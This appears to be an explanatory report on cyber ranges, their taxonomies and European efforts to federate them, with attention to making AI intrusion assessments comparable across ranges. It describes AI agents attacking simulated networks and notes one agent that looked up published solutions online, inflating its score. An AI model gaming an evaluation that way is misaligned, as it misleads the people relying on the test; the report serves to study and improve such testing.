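# Linking cyber ranges across European and allied governments, and what this could do for AI intrusion testing

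## What is a cyber range, and what does it mean to federate several?

A cyber range is an isolated copy of computer networks, including machines, software and users, on which people or programs can practise attack and defence without harming real systems. The term echoes the military firing range. Armed forces, companies, universities and government agencies use ranges to train staff, test products before release and study how attacks work. Federating ranges means making ranges with different owners usable together, through agreements and common technical interfaces.

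Researchers often cannot experiment on the real network. In *Operational Exercise Integration Recommendations for DoD Cyber Ranges*, an MIT Lincoln Laboratory report for the US Department of Defense (DoD), Hwang and Bush (2015) give three reasons: the owner may not reliably grant access, the possible damage may be intolerable, or the system may be too complex to measure properly. They place the cyber range between a live network and a pure computer simulation. A range loses some fidelity, meaning it behaves less like the network it represents, but researchers can repeat a test on it under the same conditions.

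### From the hardware up

A cyber range is built on an ordinary data centre, with racks, power, cooling, servers and staff to maintain them. According to Hwang and Bush, a range also has rooms for trainees, the particular equipment that players will attack, engineers who design tests, and specialists who imitate an adversary.

Virtualisation software runs on top of the hardware. A virtual machine is a program that behaves like a physical computer, and software called a hypervisor lets many of them share one server. Containers are a lighter alternative that package single applications and share one operating system, so they need less computing power but can imitate fewer kinds of system. *Understanding Cyber Ranges* (2020) is a buyers' guide from the European Cyber Security Organisation (ECSO), an association of companies, research centres and public administrations. It warns that containers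 alone cannot reproduce a full Windows network with Active Directory, the service that manages accounts and permissions. A range built only from containers therefore lacks much of what an intruder in an office network would go after. Some equipment cannot be virtualised, so range owners have to connect the physical device.

The owner of a cyber range can avoid a large investment by renting machines from a public cloud provider, but the provider may forbid disruptive attacks, such as flooding a server with traffic, and the owner loses some control over the data. Losing that control is a serious problem for a defence ministry, because records of an exercise can reveal how capable a country's defenders are. ECSO considers private or hybrid clouds a better fit for such users.

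Orchestration is the software layer that builds, starts, resets and removes the machines and networks. A range with a handful of machines can do without it, but hundreds or thousands would take too long to configure by hand. ECSO found older ranges weak at orchestration because the virtualisation products underneath them are designed for servers that boot once and stay on, while a range constantly creates and destroys whole networks.

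The orchestration layer builds the scenario, which consists of the target network and the events, roles and goals of the exercise. To be convincing, the target needs servers, internet services such as name lookup, software updates, news sites and social media, and simulated employees and customers who browse, send email and log in. Many ranges leave out the internet services because realistic ones are hard to build, and many automated attacks only replay recorded traffic. Both shortcuts make the exercise less realistic. Leaving out simulated users does too, because an intruder then has no everyday traffic to hide in and nobody to trick into opening an attachment.

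The top layer holds the tools for learning and scoring. They record traffic, commands and screens, and let an instructor pause the scenario or replay what a trainee did. Scoring can be as simple as collecting answers to questions, but more elaborate systems automatically check whether the defenders' services are still running and their data is intact.

All of this requires a firm line between what players may and may not attack. The *CRIS Cyber Range Lexicon*, a 2015 draft vocabulary from the US Defense Department's CRIS Working Group, draws one. Players may attack the target network and the tools inside it, but not the support tools. The networks that carry control commands and measurements are conceptually separate from the target network, so that running and observing the exercise does not disturb the target network.

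### Teams and injects

Each team in an exercise has a colour. The red team attacks and the blue team defends. The white team organises the exercise. It sets the rules of engagement, checks that everyone follows them and assesses the result. The lexicon also lists a green team, which keeps the range running, and a gray team, which plays harmless users, often with a traffic generator.

An inject is an event that the organisers introduce into the exercise, such as a phone call from a journalist who has heard about a breach, or the sudden loss of a server. The US military records the planned sequence of events in a Master Scenario Event List. The white team can change the sequence during the exercise. It also confirms whether an attack had its intended effect, which the lexicon calls shot validation.

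The same range can give very different results depending on who is on the red team. In Hwang and Bush's example, organisers might imitate a patient state attacker by giving experienced penetration testers months of access to the system beforehand, or an amateur by handing it to junior engineers on the day. A blue team that holds out against the junior engineers has shown little about how it would fare against the experienced testers, which is why Hwang and Bush insist that a test can only show security against a stated category of threat.

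### Three definitions

There is no generally accepted definition of a cyber range. CyberSec4Europe (2019), one of four EU-funded cybersecurity pilot projects, reported that the four had not agreed on a definition. It used two existing definitions, one American and one European.

The American definition comes from *Cyber Ranges*, a short leaflet for educators and employers by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It describes cyber ranges as interactive representations of an organisation's local network, systems, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet. Of the definitions compared here, it is the only one to require a legal environment as well as a safe one, and the only one to mention that ranges may be interoperable with other ranges. It leaves out the software that builds and runs the simulation.

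The European Defence Agency's *Common Staff Target for Military Cooperation on Cyber Ranges* (2013) begins with purpose instead. The agency (EDA), through which EU member states develop military capabilities together, divided a range into three:

- a research range, where armed forces develop knowledge with companies and universities;
- a simulation and test range, which reproduces a specific network in isolation so that testers can try out the effects of cyber operations on it;
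- a training and exercise range, where operators build their skills.

Neither NIST nor ECSO treats research as a separate component or mentions testing the effects of military operations. The EDA's definition includes almost no technology, and omits a simulated internet, simulated users and scoring. The agency chose to focus on training and exercises, where it expected pooling to bring benefits soonest.

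ECSO defines a cyber range as "a platform for the development, delivery and use of interactive simulation environments". The definition includes the tools for making and using the environment, because ECSO argued that most uses of a range need more than the environment itself, which is where other definitions stop. It also lists what the environment represents, including industrial and mobile systems, attacks and user activity. It omits isolation, which most people would regard as essential, and it is so broad that ECSO concedes a powerful laptop with a virtual network on it could count as an extreme example.

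The definition of a range affects what joining two of them means. If a range is a simulated network, joining two means connecting the networks. If it is a platform, the owners can also cooperate by exchanging scenarios, with each platform building its own copy of them.

### Borrowing a range, linking ranges, federating them

In its 2013 document, the EDA distinguished three degrees of cooperation. To illustrate the differences, suppose one country has a range that reproduces a container port, and another has one that reproduces a satellite ground station.

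The least demanding step is for the two countries to exchange exercise plans, training curricula and lessons learned, which each uses to improve its own range while its people continue to train at home. The next step is sharing, where the port's defenders travel to the satellite range, or log in to it remotely, and train there for a week. This requires a contract, a price and a booking calendar, but no link between the two ranges.

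Interconnection goes further by joining the two ranges over a live network link, so that they act as one larger range. The red team can then break into the ground station and corrupt the positioning data the port relies on. Ships appear to drift on the port's screens, and two blue teams that have never met must work out that they have the same problem.

The parts needed for such an exercise exist. The European Space Agency (ESA) runs a range for attacks on space systems. In *Sector-Specific Training*, de La Vallée, Iosifidis and colleagues (2022) describe a maritime course they delivered over a federation of ranges. In November 2019, ESA's range and several national ones took part in a live exercise in Helsinki. According to the European Defence Agency, all of them interacted in real time and each had its own role.

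Eight countries helped draft the 2013 document, and each of the three degrees drew interest from seven of them. Estonia, Finland and the Netherlands offered other countries time on their present or future facilities. The group considered interconnection challenging and made it a medium- to long-term goal.

The EDA and ECSO use the word "federation" differently. The EDA's chart of national ambitions uses it for the live link, which ECSO calls "integration" and treats as optional. In ECSO's account, the members of a federation agree on standards of operation: how to describe what each range can do, how to request a service, and a common scenario description language, which is a machine-readable format from which a range can build and run a scenario. ECSO's usage is more helpful because it includes cooperation that is technically much easier. For example, the owner of the satellite range could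 send a scenario file to the port country, which would then build a simple ground station on its own machines. This would require interoperability, the ability of different ranges to exchange scenarios, data and scores without anyone rebuilding them, but not a live link.

Official aims now cover both kinds of cooperation. PESCO, the EU's framework for joint defence projects, includes a project to pool and share member states' cyber range capabilities. The project also aims to standardise their ranges, partly to reduce the manual work that exercises and tests still require, according to PESCO's *Cyber Ranges Federation* (2025).

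Hwang and Bush set out three ways to organise the growing, scattered collection of ranges that the US Defense Department was funding. A monolithic range is one facility that serves every group of users. In the federated model, organisers combine capabilities from several ranges on demand, for one event at a time. The ad hoc approach ties each community of users closely to its own specialised range. The trade-off is between generality and specialisation, because a single range has to meet every group's needs, while specialised ranges suit their own users well but don't serve anyone else.

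Europe in 2013 was closest to the ad hoc pattern, since countries were building national ranges independently. Federation is meant to preserve specialisation while giving outsiders access. The American term for the result is a "logical range", which is equipment from one or more ranges, joined by a secure interconnection and isolated from everything else. Several logical ranges can run on the same hardware at the same time.

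### The case for federating

The oldest argument for federating ranges is economic. The EDA wrote in 2013 that small countries struggle to pay for a range and its staff, and that even large countries have difficulty using theirs enough to justify the cost. If a country short of capacity uses another's range when it would otherwise be idle, both gain, and slots that no exercise needs can go to research or equipment testing. The reasoning is sound, but the EDA document gives no occupancy figures to support it. It also lists the risk that national users might leave too little capacity to share. Sharing also does little good if every country wants the range in the same month.

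A second argument concerns attacks that cross sectors. Oikonomou, Mengidis and colleagues (2021), in *ECHO Federated Cyber Range*, argue that a range well equipped for one sector usually lacks equipment for others, and that no single organisation can easily afford the machines and expertise for all of them. Mario Beccia, the EDA's project officer for cyber defence in 2019, similarly said that very few national ranges can realistically simulate all the threats, the assets under threat and the defences. Both sources were promoting federations, which is a reason to treat their claims with some caution. But the claim about expertise is hard to dispute, because a team that has spent years reproducing power plants will not be able to produce a believable port in a month.

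Oikonomou and colleagues also argue that one range cannot realistically host an exercise with hundreds or thousands of virtual machines. This is the weaker part of their case, because an owner can rent more servers, at least where secrecy permits a public cloud, while expertise in cranes or satellites is harder to acquire.

Their own example is an exercise for the energy sector. An attacker who wants to destabilise a country politically causes small, untraceable disruptions at several electricity producers, which cascade into outages. Each producer has an office network, physical security and industrial controls, and the defenders at different plants have to cooperate to see the pattern. Three companies, VisionSpace, RHEA and Guardtime, each supplied part of the scenario from their own ranges. The exercise combines specialists' strengths, but within a single sector. An EU-funded project described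 in CORDIS's *Cybersecurity simulation covers multiple domains* comes closer to working across sectors. Its training used federated ranges to let staff practise responses in other fields as well as their own, and almost 100 experts took part in and evaluated it.

Ranges can also test AI agents as attackers. An AI agent is an AI model that plans, uses tools and acts over many steps with little or no human help. An AI intrusion assessment puts an agent in the red team's place and measures how far it can get in attacking a simulated network from end to end. Governments might want comparable results because otherwise an agent could score low in one country and high in another only because the two ranges differ.

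## Do the NIST and ECSO taxonomies let two ranges be compared?

Before two governments can compare results from their ranges, they need to describe the ranges in the same terms. NIST, ECSO, a group of researchers in Denmark and the International Telecommunication Union have each published a way to do this. A buyer can use these documents to see which features two ranges share, but none of them contains enough information to predict whether an intruder would get equally far on both.

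### NIST's four types

In September 2023 NIST published *The Cyber Range: A Guide*, the work of the community group around NICE, its cybersecurity education programme. The guide sorts ranges into four types according to what they run on:

- A simulation range consists of virtual machines on ordinary servers. Its staff can rebuild it quickly, but they often use standard machine templates that only loosely match a particular organisation, and delays on the virtual network can be erratic and unrealistic.
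- An overlay range runs on top of a real network, with real servers and storage. This improves fidelity, but the hardware is costly and an exercise can damage the network underneath.
- An emulation range has its own dedicated equipment, on which the owners reproduce the layout of an existing network and add generated traffic and attacks. It can come very close to the real thing, at the price of tying up physical machines.
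- A hybrid range combines any of these, so its fidelity depends on the mix.

A range's type is only a rough guide to its fidelity. Intruders mostly attack software and passwords, and a virtual machine can reproduce both exactly. A simulation range with careful copies of a ministry's own servers may therefore be a more realistic target than an emulation range with generic software on expensive hardware.

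Authors also define the terms differently. Ear, Remy and Xu (2023), in *Towards Automated Cyber Range Design*, measure fidelity by the ratio of simulation to emulation in a range. They define simulation as a model that captures only selected properties of the original. In NIST's scheme, a virtual machine running a genuine copy of Windows belongs to a simulation range, even though it behaves like Windows in nearly every respect. Two owners who both report that their range is "mostly simulation" may therefore mean quite different things.

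The guide also contains a checklist for people choosing a range. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (Kampourakis, Kavallieratos and colleagues, 2025) reports that it covers supported use cases, where the range runs, how far users can customise scenarios, alignment with standards, scalability and vendor support. NIST does not score or rank ranges, and it advises organisations to define their own requirements first. This makes sense for the guide's readers, who work in education, certification and workforce training. A single ranking would hide the fact that a range that suits thirty beginners may be useless for a power company.

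### ECSO's functions and boxes

ECSO's 2020 paper, which defines a range as a platform, includes a table showing which of nine functions are useful for each of ten use cases. The functions include orchestration, simulated attacks, simulated users, data collection and scoring. The use cases include security testing, research, recruitment and national competitions. ECSO calls functions "desirable" rather than required, because staff can often do the work of a missing function manually. The table is therefore a better guide to how much labour a use case will take than to whether a range can support it.

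Security testing is the use case closest to an AI intrusion assessment, and the table marks only one function for it, attack simulation. For security research, the table also marks simulated users and data collection. Scoring is marked as desirable for training, education and competitions, but not for testing or research. These choices are odd if the aim is to measure an attacker, because nobody can reliably establish how far the attacker got without data collection.

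ECSO's *Cyber Range Features Checklist & List of European Providers* (2025), the latest of several editions since 2022, is much more detailed than NIST's list. It began as the requirements of one buyer, an Irish higher-education programme called Cyber Skills, and ECSO's members then refined it and extended NIST's list. The checklist is meant for procurement, so a buyer can put the features into a tender and have each provider fill in the form, adding evidence "if necessary".

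The boxes cover virtualisation products, industrial protocols, team roles and much else. Under realism, a provider can tick traffic generation, simulation of human behaviour and "Cyber Defence automation". Other boxes record whether users can save and resume a scenario, import one from a compatible source, or run several copies in parallel. Federation appears under scalability, as the ability to work with remote orchestrators and federate with other scenarios.

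Few of the answers are quantities. A provider can promise availability above 95 or 99 percent and state how many machines its hardware supports, but the form has no field for software versions, network delay or how the range returns to a known state between attempts. The question closest to measurement is about testing. A provider can tick that it offers test timelines and configuration of the targets, but the buyer doesn't learn how the targets are configured in any particular test.

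The accompanying list describes about 25 platforms, five of them open source, mostly in promotional language. It includes both PrepJam, which leads groups through a story and asks them to make decisions, and RGCE, a Finnish range with a simulated internet and automated users. Of the two, only RGCE would make sense for an intrusion test. Some entries also describe features the form doesn't ask about. CybExer, for example, lets trainees return a virtual machine to an earlier snapshot, which is part of what a tester would want to know about resets.

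### Turning the boxes into a score

Kampourakis and colleagues object that both checklists show whether a feature is present, and not how well it works or how much it matters. They propose ten criteria, each with a score from 1 to 5, and combine them into a weighted sum:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀

Here sᵢ is the range's score on criterion i, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion, with all the weights adding up to 1. To set the weights, the researchers had ChatGPT 5 play a panel of four kinds of expert and compare the criteria in pairs. Realism and fidelity got a weight of 0.317, security and isolation 0.254, training effectiveness 0.130 and cost only 0.016.

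They then scored two ranges using published descriptions. PowerCyber, an electricity-grid testbed with real industrial hardware, received 3.28, and ENIGMA, a digital model of a vehicle's internal network, received 2.65. The 3.28 appears to be an arithmetic error, since the paper's weights and scores give about 3.09, but PowerCyber still scores higher.

This improves on a checklist because evaluators have to publish what each score means and why they gave it. But it has two problems as a basis for comparing test results. First, PowerCyber got the lowest mark for maintainability because its description did not discuss the subject, so the score partly measures how thorough the documentation is. Second, a weighted sum lets one quality make up for another. A range that loses a point on realism can recover it with about two and a half points on training effectiveness, but the two changes would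 not be equivalent to an intruder. Kampourakis and colleagues call the weights illustrative until human experts have checked them.

### The Danish review and the ITU vocabulary

In *A Systematic Review of Cyber Range Taxonomies*, Lillemets, Bashir Jawad and colleagues (2025) at the Technical University of Denmark tried to organize the field's many classifications. They searched for taxonomies and literature reviews from 2014 to 2024, narrowed 242 records to 18 studies, and built a draft taxonomy mainly from two widely cited ones. They then refined the draft using 206 studies, with an emphasis on architecture and technology since 2019. Finally, they checked the result against the same literature and removed overlaps.

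The final version has seven dimensions: scenario, environment, teaming, learning, monitoring, management and technology, which is new. The reviewers found that earlier taxonomies described what a range could do but scattered the technology behind it across other headings. The new dimension covers virtualisation, software tools, AI, on-site hosting and federation. They kept federation because it affects how sites pool resources and how much delay users experience. They also noted that it makes orchestration harder and raises the question of whether partners can trust each other's data.

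The reviewers dropped a planned economic dimension because too few studies dealt with costs, and those that did had no standard method. They also found that governance and regulation are missing from the taxonomy, and they have not yet tested it in practical case studies. The taxonomy should give each range exactly one characteristic per dimension, but a federation of two hybrid ranges fits both "hybrid" and "federation", which are both types of environment.

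The most important decision for measurement was to remove two items, operating system and connection, as "conceptually superfluous", on the grounds that every range runs some operating system and every distributed system uses network protocols. This is reasonable for a classification, particularly one whose creators wanted to avoid details that date quickly. But an attack that works on one version of Windows may fail on the next, so a test's result can depend on a detail the classification leaves out.

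*Federated testbeds taxonomy* (2024), from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, has a narrower aim. It provides a vocabulary for telecoms test facilities and has no mandatory provisions. It defines a federation as an interconnection that lets a user run tests across several facilities without approaching each owner, while each facility can still work alone. This is closer to the European Defence Agency's live link than to ECSO's looser arrangement. A facility is "federatable" if it conforms to a reference model for federations. Two conforming ranges should be able to work together, but they could still give an attacker very different targets.

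### The same boxes and a different result

Suppose two countries run the same exercise on their national ranges, North and South. The target is an invented company with six servers, each holding a hidden file, and an AI agent has 60 minutes to collect the files. Both ranges use the same virtualisation product, simulate human users, automate defence, and can save and resume a scenario. The two countries tick the same boxes on ECSO's form.

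The exercise calls for a particular web server product. North installs the release that the designers used, which has a known flaw, and the agent breaks in within ten minutes. South's build software downloads the current release, which fixes the flaw. There, the agent tries to exploit the flaw, fails, and starts guessing the administrator's password.

A message takes 2 milliseconds to reach the server and return on North, and 80 milliseconds on South, where the agent connects from another country. If each guess needs five round trips and the agent makes one guess at a time, it can make 6,000 guesses a minute on North and 150 on South. A list of 3,000 common passwords would take half a minute on North and 20 minutes on South.

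The defences differ too. North's defender only logs alerts. South's blocks any address that keeps failing to log in, but takes ten minutes to react. It cuts the agent off after 1,500 guesses, halfway down the list. The agent would have finished the list with time to spare if South had no defender, or before the defender reacted if South had North's shorter delay. Only the delay and the defender together stop the agent, so testers could not make the scores comparable by subtracting a fixed allowance for delay.

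Now suppose the testers repeat the exercise ten times. At North, they delete every machine and build new ones between attempts. At South, they resume a copy saved after the first attempt, with the agent's address still blocked, so the other nine attempts fail immediately. They report that the agent usually collects all six files at North and fails all ten times at South, although the first failure at South caused the other nine.

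The numbers are invented, but real experiments have produced differences just as large. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken, attacked a network of six machines. With no defender, it captured all six flags, the hidden files that prove access, in under 30 minutes. When a second AI agent with control of every machine defended the network, the attacker captured none in an hour.

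The result of zero flags should be read with caution. The defender's measures included firewall rules that drop traffic by default, and on a network of 30 machines such rules made every server unreachable. A real company could not protect itself by shutting off its own services. Three of the nine authors also work for a company that sells ranges, and the table gives only one result for each set-up. Still, the drop from six flags to none is large enough to show that a checklist with one box for automated defence is inadequate.

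The same experiments show how other conditions affect scores:

- On a commercial training lab with 27 flags, the older Opus 4.5 made ten attempts in one set-up. Eight ended with at most one flag because the network connection dropped or a tool hung. The best attempt reached eight flags. An average of the ten would have said more about the connection than about the model.
- In two undefended attempts on the same company network, the attacker took over 6 and then 11 of 13 machines. Crashing workstations held back the first attempt, though the researchers were also trying out different agent set-ups.
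- In another test, a weaker defending agent put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network. The attacker still took over no machines, mainly because the scenario already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts. The attempt lasted under five hours, whereas the undefended attacker had needed about 48 hours over several sessions, so time probably mattered as well.

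### What a taxonomy would need to record

The table sets the missing information against the nearest entry on ECSO's 2025 form.

| What to record | Nearest entry on the form | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact software versions, patches and password settings | Library of machine templates | Opens or closes routes into the network |
| Delay, capacity and reliability of the attacker's connection | Minimum availability | Limits how much the attacker can try in the time allowed |
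| What defends the network, when it starts and what it may block | "Cyber Defence automation" | Can turn complete success into complete failure |
| Starting state and method of reset | Save and resume | Decides whether repeated attempts are independent |
| What the attacker can reach on the internet | Internet connection | May let an agent look up the solution |
| A complete attack that has worked on this copy | None | Separates a weak attacker from a broken range |
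| Definition of success and the logs that staff keep | Performance assessment and reports | Lets outsiders check the score |

Internet access is the only entry on the form that already covers roughly the right information, although it is meant to record whether machines can download packages. It matters particularly for AI agents. In one attempt on the commercial lab, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had to discard a score of 19 flags because the agent had found published solutions online, and they could verify only 14.

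*RangeFactory* (2026), which describes software that builds ranges automatically, shows why a range needs a working attack. The software produced 1,840 candidate ranges that passed its design checks, but it could complete a full attack on only 1,148 (62 percent). If an agent had scored zero on one of the others, the testers would not have known whether the agent or the range was at fault. A completed attack shows that a range can be solved, but it does not show how hard the range is, because there may be other routes.

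Researchers who build testbeds for experiments already record much of this, although the Danish reviewers left testbeds out of their taxonomy because the word had become too broad. *NetSecBed* (2026) describes a testbed that divides repeated runs into warm-up, attack and cool-down phases and keeps the raw traffic and logs. *A Cloud Continuum Research Infrastructure for Distributed CPS Experimentation* (2026) describes an infrastructure that records each run's resources, timing, active services and inputs, so that others can repeat the run or change one setting. Its experiments concern sensors and energy data, but the same kind of record would suit an intrusion test.

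Defences need to be described in similar detail. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends reporting the exact versions and rules of monitoring software, and counting separately the events that it logged, detected, raised an alert about and acted on. In the invented example, these counts would have shown that North's defence only logged attacks while South's acted on them. Partners also need to know how much an owner will let them see. *Federated Cybersecurity Testbed as a Service (FCTaaS)* (2026) grades this from very low to very high. This is more informative than a yes or no, but two ranges with the same grade could still withhold different things.

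Records like these are only useful if the testers have decided what they are measuring. In 2015, Hwang and Bush recommended linking a test's objectives to metrics, success criteria and things staff can observe on the system. For an intrusion test, that means agreeing in advance whether an agent succeeds by reading one file, by controlling a certain number of machines, or by doing either without alerting the defenders.

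NIST, ECSO and the Danish reviewers did not set out to support measurement. NIST wrote for educators and ECSO for buyers, while the reviewers wanted a classification that would last. A tender that specified every patch would be out of date by the time the contract was signed. A taxonomy can record the stable facts about a range, such as how it is reset and which kinds of defence it supports. Software versions, measured delay and the starting state change between runs, so they belong in a record attached to each run. A scenario description language could hold part of that record. Even with complete records, governments would need repeated runs and statistical tests to separate the effect of the range from the agent's ability.

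## How far have European defence ministries got in linking their ranges?

European defence ministries have publicly demonstrated one working link between their cyber ranges, at an exercise in Helsinki on 6 November 2019. Their other joint work on ranges since 2012 has mostly produced requirements, designs, agreements and a community of specialists. This work has run through two projects with almost the same name. The EDA launched the Cyber Ranges Federation in 2017, and Estonia began coordinating the Cyber Ranges Federations under PESCO in 2021.

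### What eight countries asked for in 2013

The EDA first proposed multinational cooperation on ranges in June 2012 as part of its "pooling and sharing" agenda, under which EU countries with tight defence budgets would use one another's facilities. The agency held two workshops to find out who was interested, and Estonia hosted a third in Tallinn. Eight countries then prepared the Common Staff Target of November 2013, a statement of what the armed forces need, written before anyone decides what to build.

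The eight countries wanted to make existing ranges easier to book, keep them busier and raise the standard of cyber defence training across Europe. Testing was a lower priority, and they planned only to investigate whether the ranges could support tests of how well equipment and software withstand attack. Anyone who now hopes to use a European federation for measurement would be using a system that its founders designed for training.

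Each country filled in a questionnaire about its ambitions, and the European Defence Agency published the answers:

| Country | Improve its own range | Share ranges | Federate ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Czech Republic | Yes | – | – |
| Estonia | Yes | Yes, and offers its own | Yes |
| Finland | Yes | Yes, and offers its own | Yes |
| Greece | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ireland | – | Yes | Yes |
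| Lithuania | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes, and offers its own | Yes |

"Federate" here means the live link, which every country except the Czech Republic said it wanted. Saying so did not commit them to anything, and far fewer offered a range of their own.

The EDA divided the work into five stages, which it called spirals because each would start with a review of what the earlier ones had produced. In this project, "initial operational capability" meant an agreed set of legal and financial terms for using other countries' ranges, rather than a first usable version of the equipment, as in most military projects. Austria and Estonia were to draft the terms by July 2014. The middle stages would add a pool of scenarios (the Netherlands offered the first one), a booking system and a common architecture. The countries would write the technical interfaces, show that a link was feasible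 and build it only in the last stage. The EDA expected full operation in early 2018.

This order let the countries use a shared scenario or a standard contract as soon as it was ready, even if the link never came. But it also put the link behind four other stages, so a delay in any of them would delay the link. The EDA described its dates as estimates, and one of the risks it listed was that legal work might hold up the whole project.

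### Three and a half years to get started

The project's start slipped by about a year. The European Defence Agency (EDA) had wanted a business case by summer 2014, so that governments could set aside money for a project starting in 2015. In July 2015 it announced that the military requirements had been endorsed. Shephard Media's *EDA cyber ranges project gets approval* (2015) reported that the working group would settle the project arrangements by late 2015 and start implementation in early 2016. The target for full operation was still 2018.

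The EDA launched the project in May 2017, three and a half years after the 2013 staff target. According to Shephard Media's *EDA launches cyber project*, eleven states took part and the work would last 36 months. It would therefore end in 2020, about two years after the original date for full operation. Austria, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Ireland and the Netherlands had helped write the staff target. Belgium, Germany, Latvia, Portugal and Sweden were new, and the Czech Republic and Lithuania were no longer in the group.

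The new schedule had two stages instead of five, with 30 work packages in total. The Netherlands would lead the first 19 over 18 months. After a review of the results, Finland would lead the remaining 11. The EDA was also developing a website for coordinating training and exercises, which it expected to have running by the end of 2017.

Once the work had started, it kept reasonably well to this schedule. Finland opened the second stage on 5 September 2018, sixteen months after the launch. The European Defence Agency's *Cyber Ranges Federation Project reaches new milestone* (2018) reports that the first stage had by then produced formal requirements and a draft high-level architecture for linking national ranges. NATO had followed this stage as an observer, but the coordination website was still in testing.

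Six states also signed a memorandum of understanding in 2018, confirming that they intended to contribute their ranges. This was the nearest equivalent to the terms of use that the 2013 plan had promised for July 2014, and it came about four years late. The EDA expected more members to sign before the end of 2018. At this point the federation had a draft design and a statement of intent from just over half its members, but it had not yet shown a link between any two ranges.

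### What the Helsinki demonstration connected

The ranges were linked fourteen months later, in a live-fire exercise organised by the European Defence Agency (EDA) and the Finnish defence ministry. In a live-fire exercise, one team carries out real attacks on an isolated network while another defends it. According to *EDA's growing role in cybersecurity*, experts from Finland, Estonia, Sweden, Latvia and the European Space Agency (ESA) attended and supported the event. National ranges and ESA's range exchanged traffic in real time.

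The organisers joined the ranges with a software-defined wide area network (SD-WAN). In an SD-WAN, software at each site sends traffic to the other sites over whatever connections are available, usually through encrypted tunnels, and a central controller sets the rules for all the sites. This suits a federation of ranges because the owners do not need a dedicated cable between every pair of sites, and the organisers can set up the connections for one exercise and remove them afterwards.

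Mario Beccia, the EDA's project officer, said the organisers give each partner part of the scenario, and at an agreed time they combine the parts into a complete training environment. The EDA did not publish the parts used in Helsinki. ESA presumably supplied the space systems, since that is what its range is for.

The EDA's account is good evidence that a live link existed on the day, but it gives an engineer little basis for judging the link. It doesn't give the number of ranges or machines, the delay between sites, or how long the exercise and its preparation took. It lists the countries that sent experts but doesn't identify the owners of the connected ranges. If the two groups are the same, four of the project's eleven member states took part, plus ESA.

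Computer Weekly's *Finnish government supports local authorities in cyber security initiative* adds only that the exercise takes place in October and that teams from different countries attack one another. The rest of its description is so close to the EDA's that it probably comes from the same announcement.

The EDA wanted a three-year second phase after Helsinki to create new standards and protocols, so that all the participants' services could communicate with one another. It hoped this would make set-up much faster. It would have had little reason to pursue either aim if the organisers could already add another country's range quickly and routinely. Helsinki was most likely a temporary connection that took a good deal of preparation for a single event.

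The countries had also changed the order of the 2013 plan, demonstrating a link first and leaving much of the standardisation until later. This was a sensible way to find out whether a link was possible, and it gave the defence officials meeting in Helsinki something to see. But without common standards, the organisers of the next exercise have to repeat much of the work.

### The second phase, from 2020

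The second phase began in 2020 and consisted of smaller sub-projects. The European Defence Agency's *Cyber Ranges Federation Project* (2021), a two-page factsheet, describes three:

- a business case for using AI in cyber defence exercises, with a follow-on project to try out one of its ideas;
- a formal language for defining exercises, with software to deploy a scenario automatically;
- a shared service that shows what is happening during an exercise and partly automates the scoring.

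The exercise language and the scoring service matter more for getting comparable results than the Helsinki link does, because linked ranges can still differ in their targets and scoring. All three sub-projects were still under way in July 2021. The AI sub-project was about using AI to support exercises, and the EDA did not present it as a way to measure what an AI system can do.

By then membership had fallen from eleven countries to eight. Greece, Ireland, the Netherlands and Portugal had left, and Italy had joined the remaining members, Austria, Belgium, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Latvia and Sweden. Two of the three countries that led the project in 2017 were among those that left, including the Netherlands, which had run the first stage. Only Austria, Estonia and Finland remained from the eight countries behind the 2013 document. The EDA gave no reasons for the changes.

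The EDA had also changed how it described the goal. In 2018 it wrote of a system to link national ranges, but in 2021 it wrote of linking national "cyber defence exercises communities", including those of countries with no range. The factsheet still shows range operators and users forming one network, but the diagram is titled "Envisioned End-state".

The table sets the five stages of the 2013 plan against what the countries had achieved by July 2021.

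| Stage in the 2013 plan | Position in July 2021 | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for using other countries' ranges, due July 2014 | Memorandum with six signatures in 2018, then a governance model | Documents |
| Shared scenarios and a training curriculum | Formal exercise language in development | Unfinished |
| Booking system and exchange of experience | Coordination website in testing in 2018; active group of specialists | Trial software and a community |
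| Common architecture | Draft in 2018, fuller version by the end of 2019 | Document |
| Interfaces and a live link, with full operation due early 2018 | One exercise in November 2019; new standards in preparation | Temporary working link |

The community is an achievement, because people who ran military ranges in different countries had few ways to share what they had learned before 2017. The EDA considered the project one of the first European attempts to bring them together. Specialists who know one another will also find it easier to set up the next link. But in 2021, a government that wanted to run a test across several ranges would still have had to set up a connection specially for that test.

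### A second federation under PESCO

Estonia's project began in November 2021 under Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), a part of the EU treaties first used in December 2017. According to *PESCO at the Crossroads* (Hofer and Leuprecht, 2026), countries that join make binding commitments to spend more on defence, harmonise military standards, make their forces better able to operate together, fill capability gaps and take part in joint equipment programmes. Every EU member except Malta now belongs.

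PESCO's binding commitments are general, and none obliges a ministry to connect its cyber range to a neighbour's. Governments take the decisions themselves, and no country has to act against what it sees as its core interests. PESCO gives a project formal status and an annual review, but no power to make its members deliver.

The members of the project are Estonia, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Finland, France, Italy and Luxembourg. The observers are the Czech Republic, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Poland, Romania and Sweden. Cordet (2026) explains in *X-Ray (or Post-Mortem?) of Permanent Structured Cooperation and Insights for European Cooperation* that members take decisions unanimously and the coordinator has no more say than the others, while observers usually attend meetings and give their views but have no influence on decisions. Sweden and Latvia both sent experts to Helsinki, but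 as observers they do not help decide what this federation does.

The members set four criteria for success:

- Most members of the EDA's project join this one as members or observers.
- A permanent federation is open to the relevant users, and they use it.
- Countries improve and pay for ranges together, for example through the European Defence Fund, which finances joint military research and development.
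- The project cooperates with other PESCO projects on cyber defence.

Only the second criterion requires a working federation, so a project could meet the other three without connecting any ranges. The members met the first almost immediately, because all eight countries on the EDA's 2021 list joined, five as members and three as observers.

### Switzerland joins

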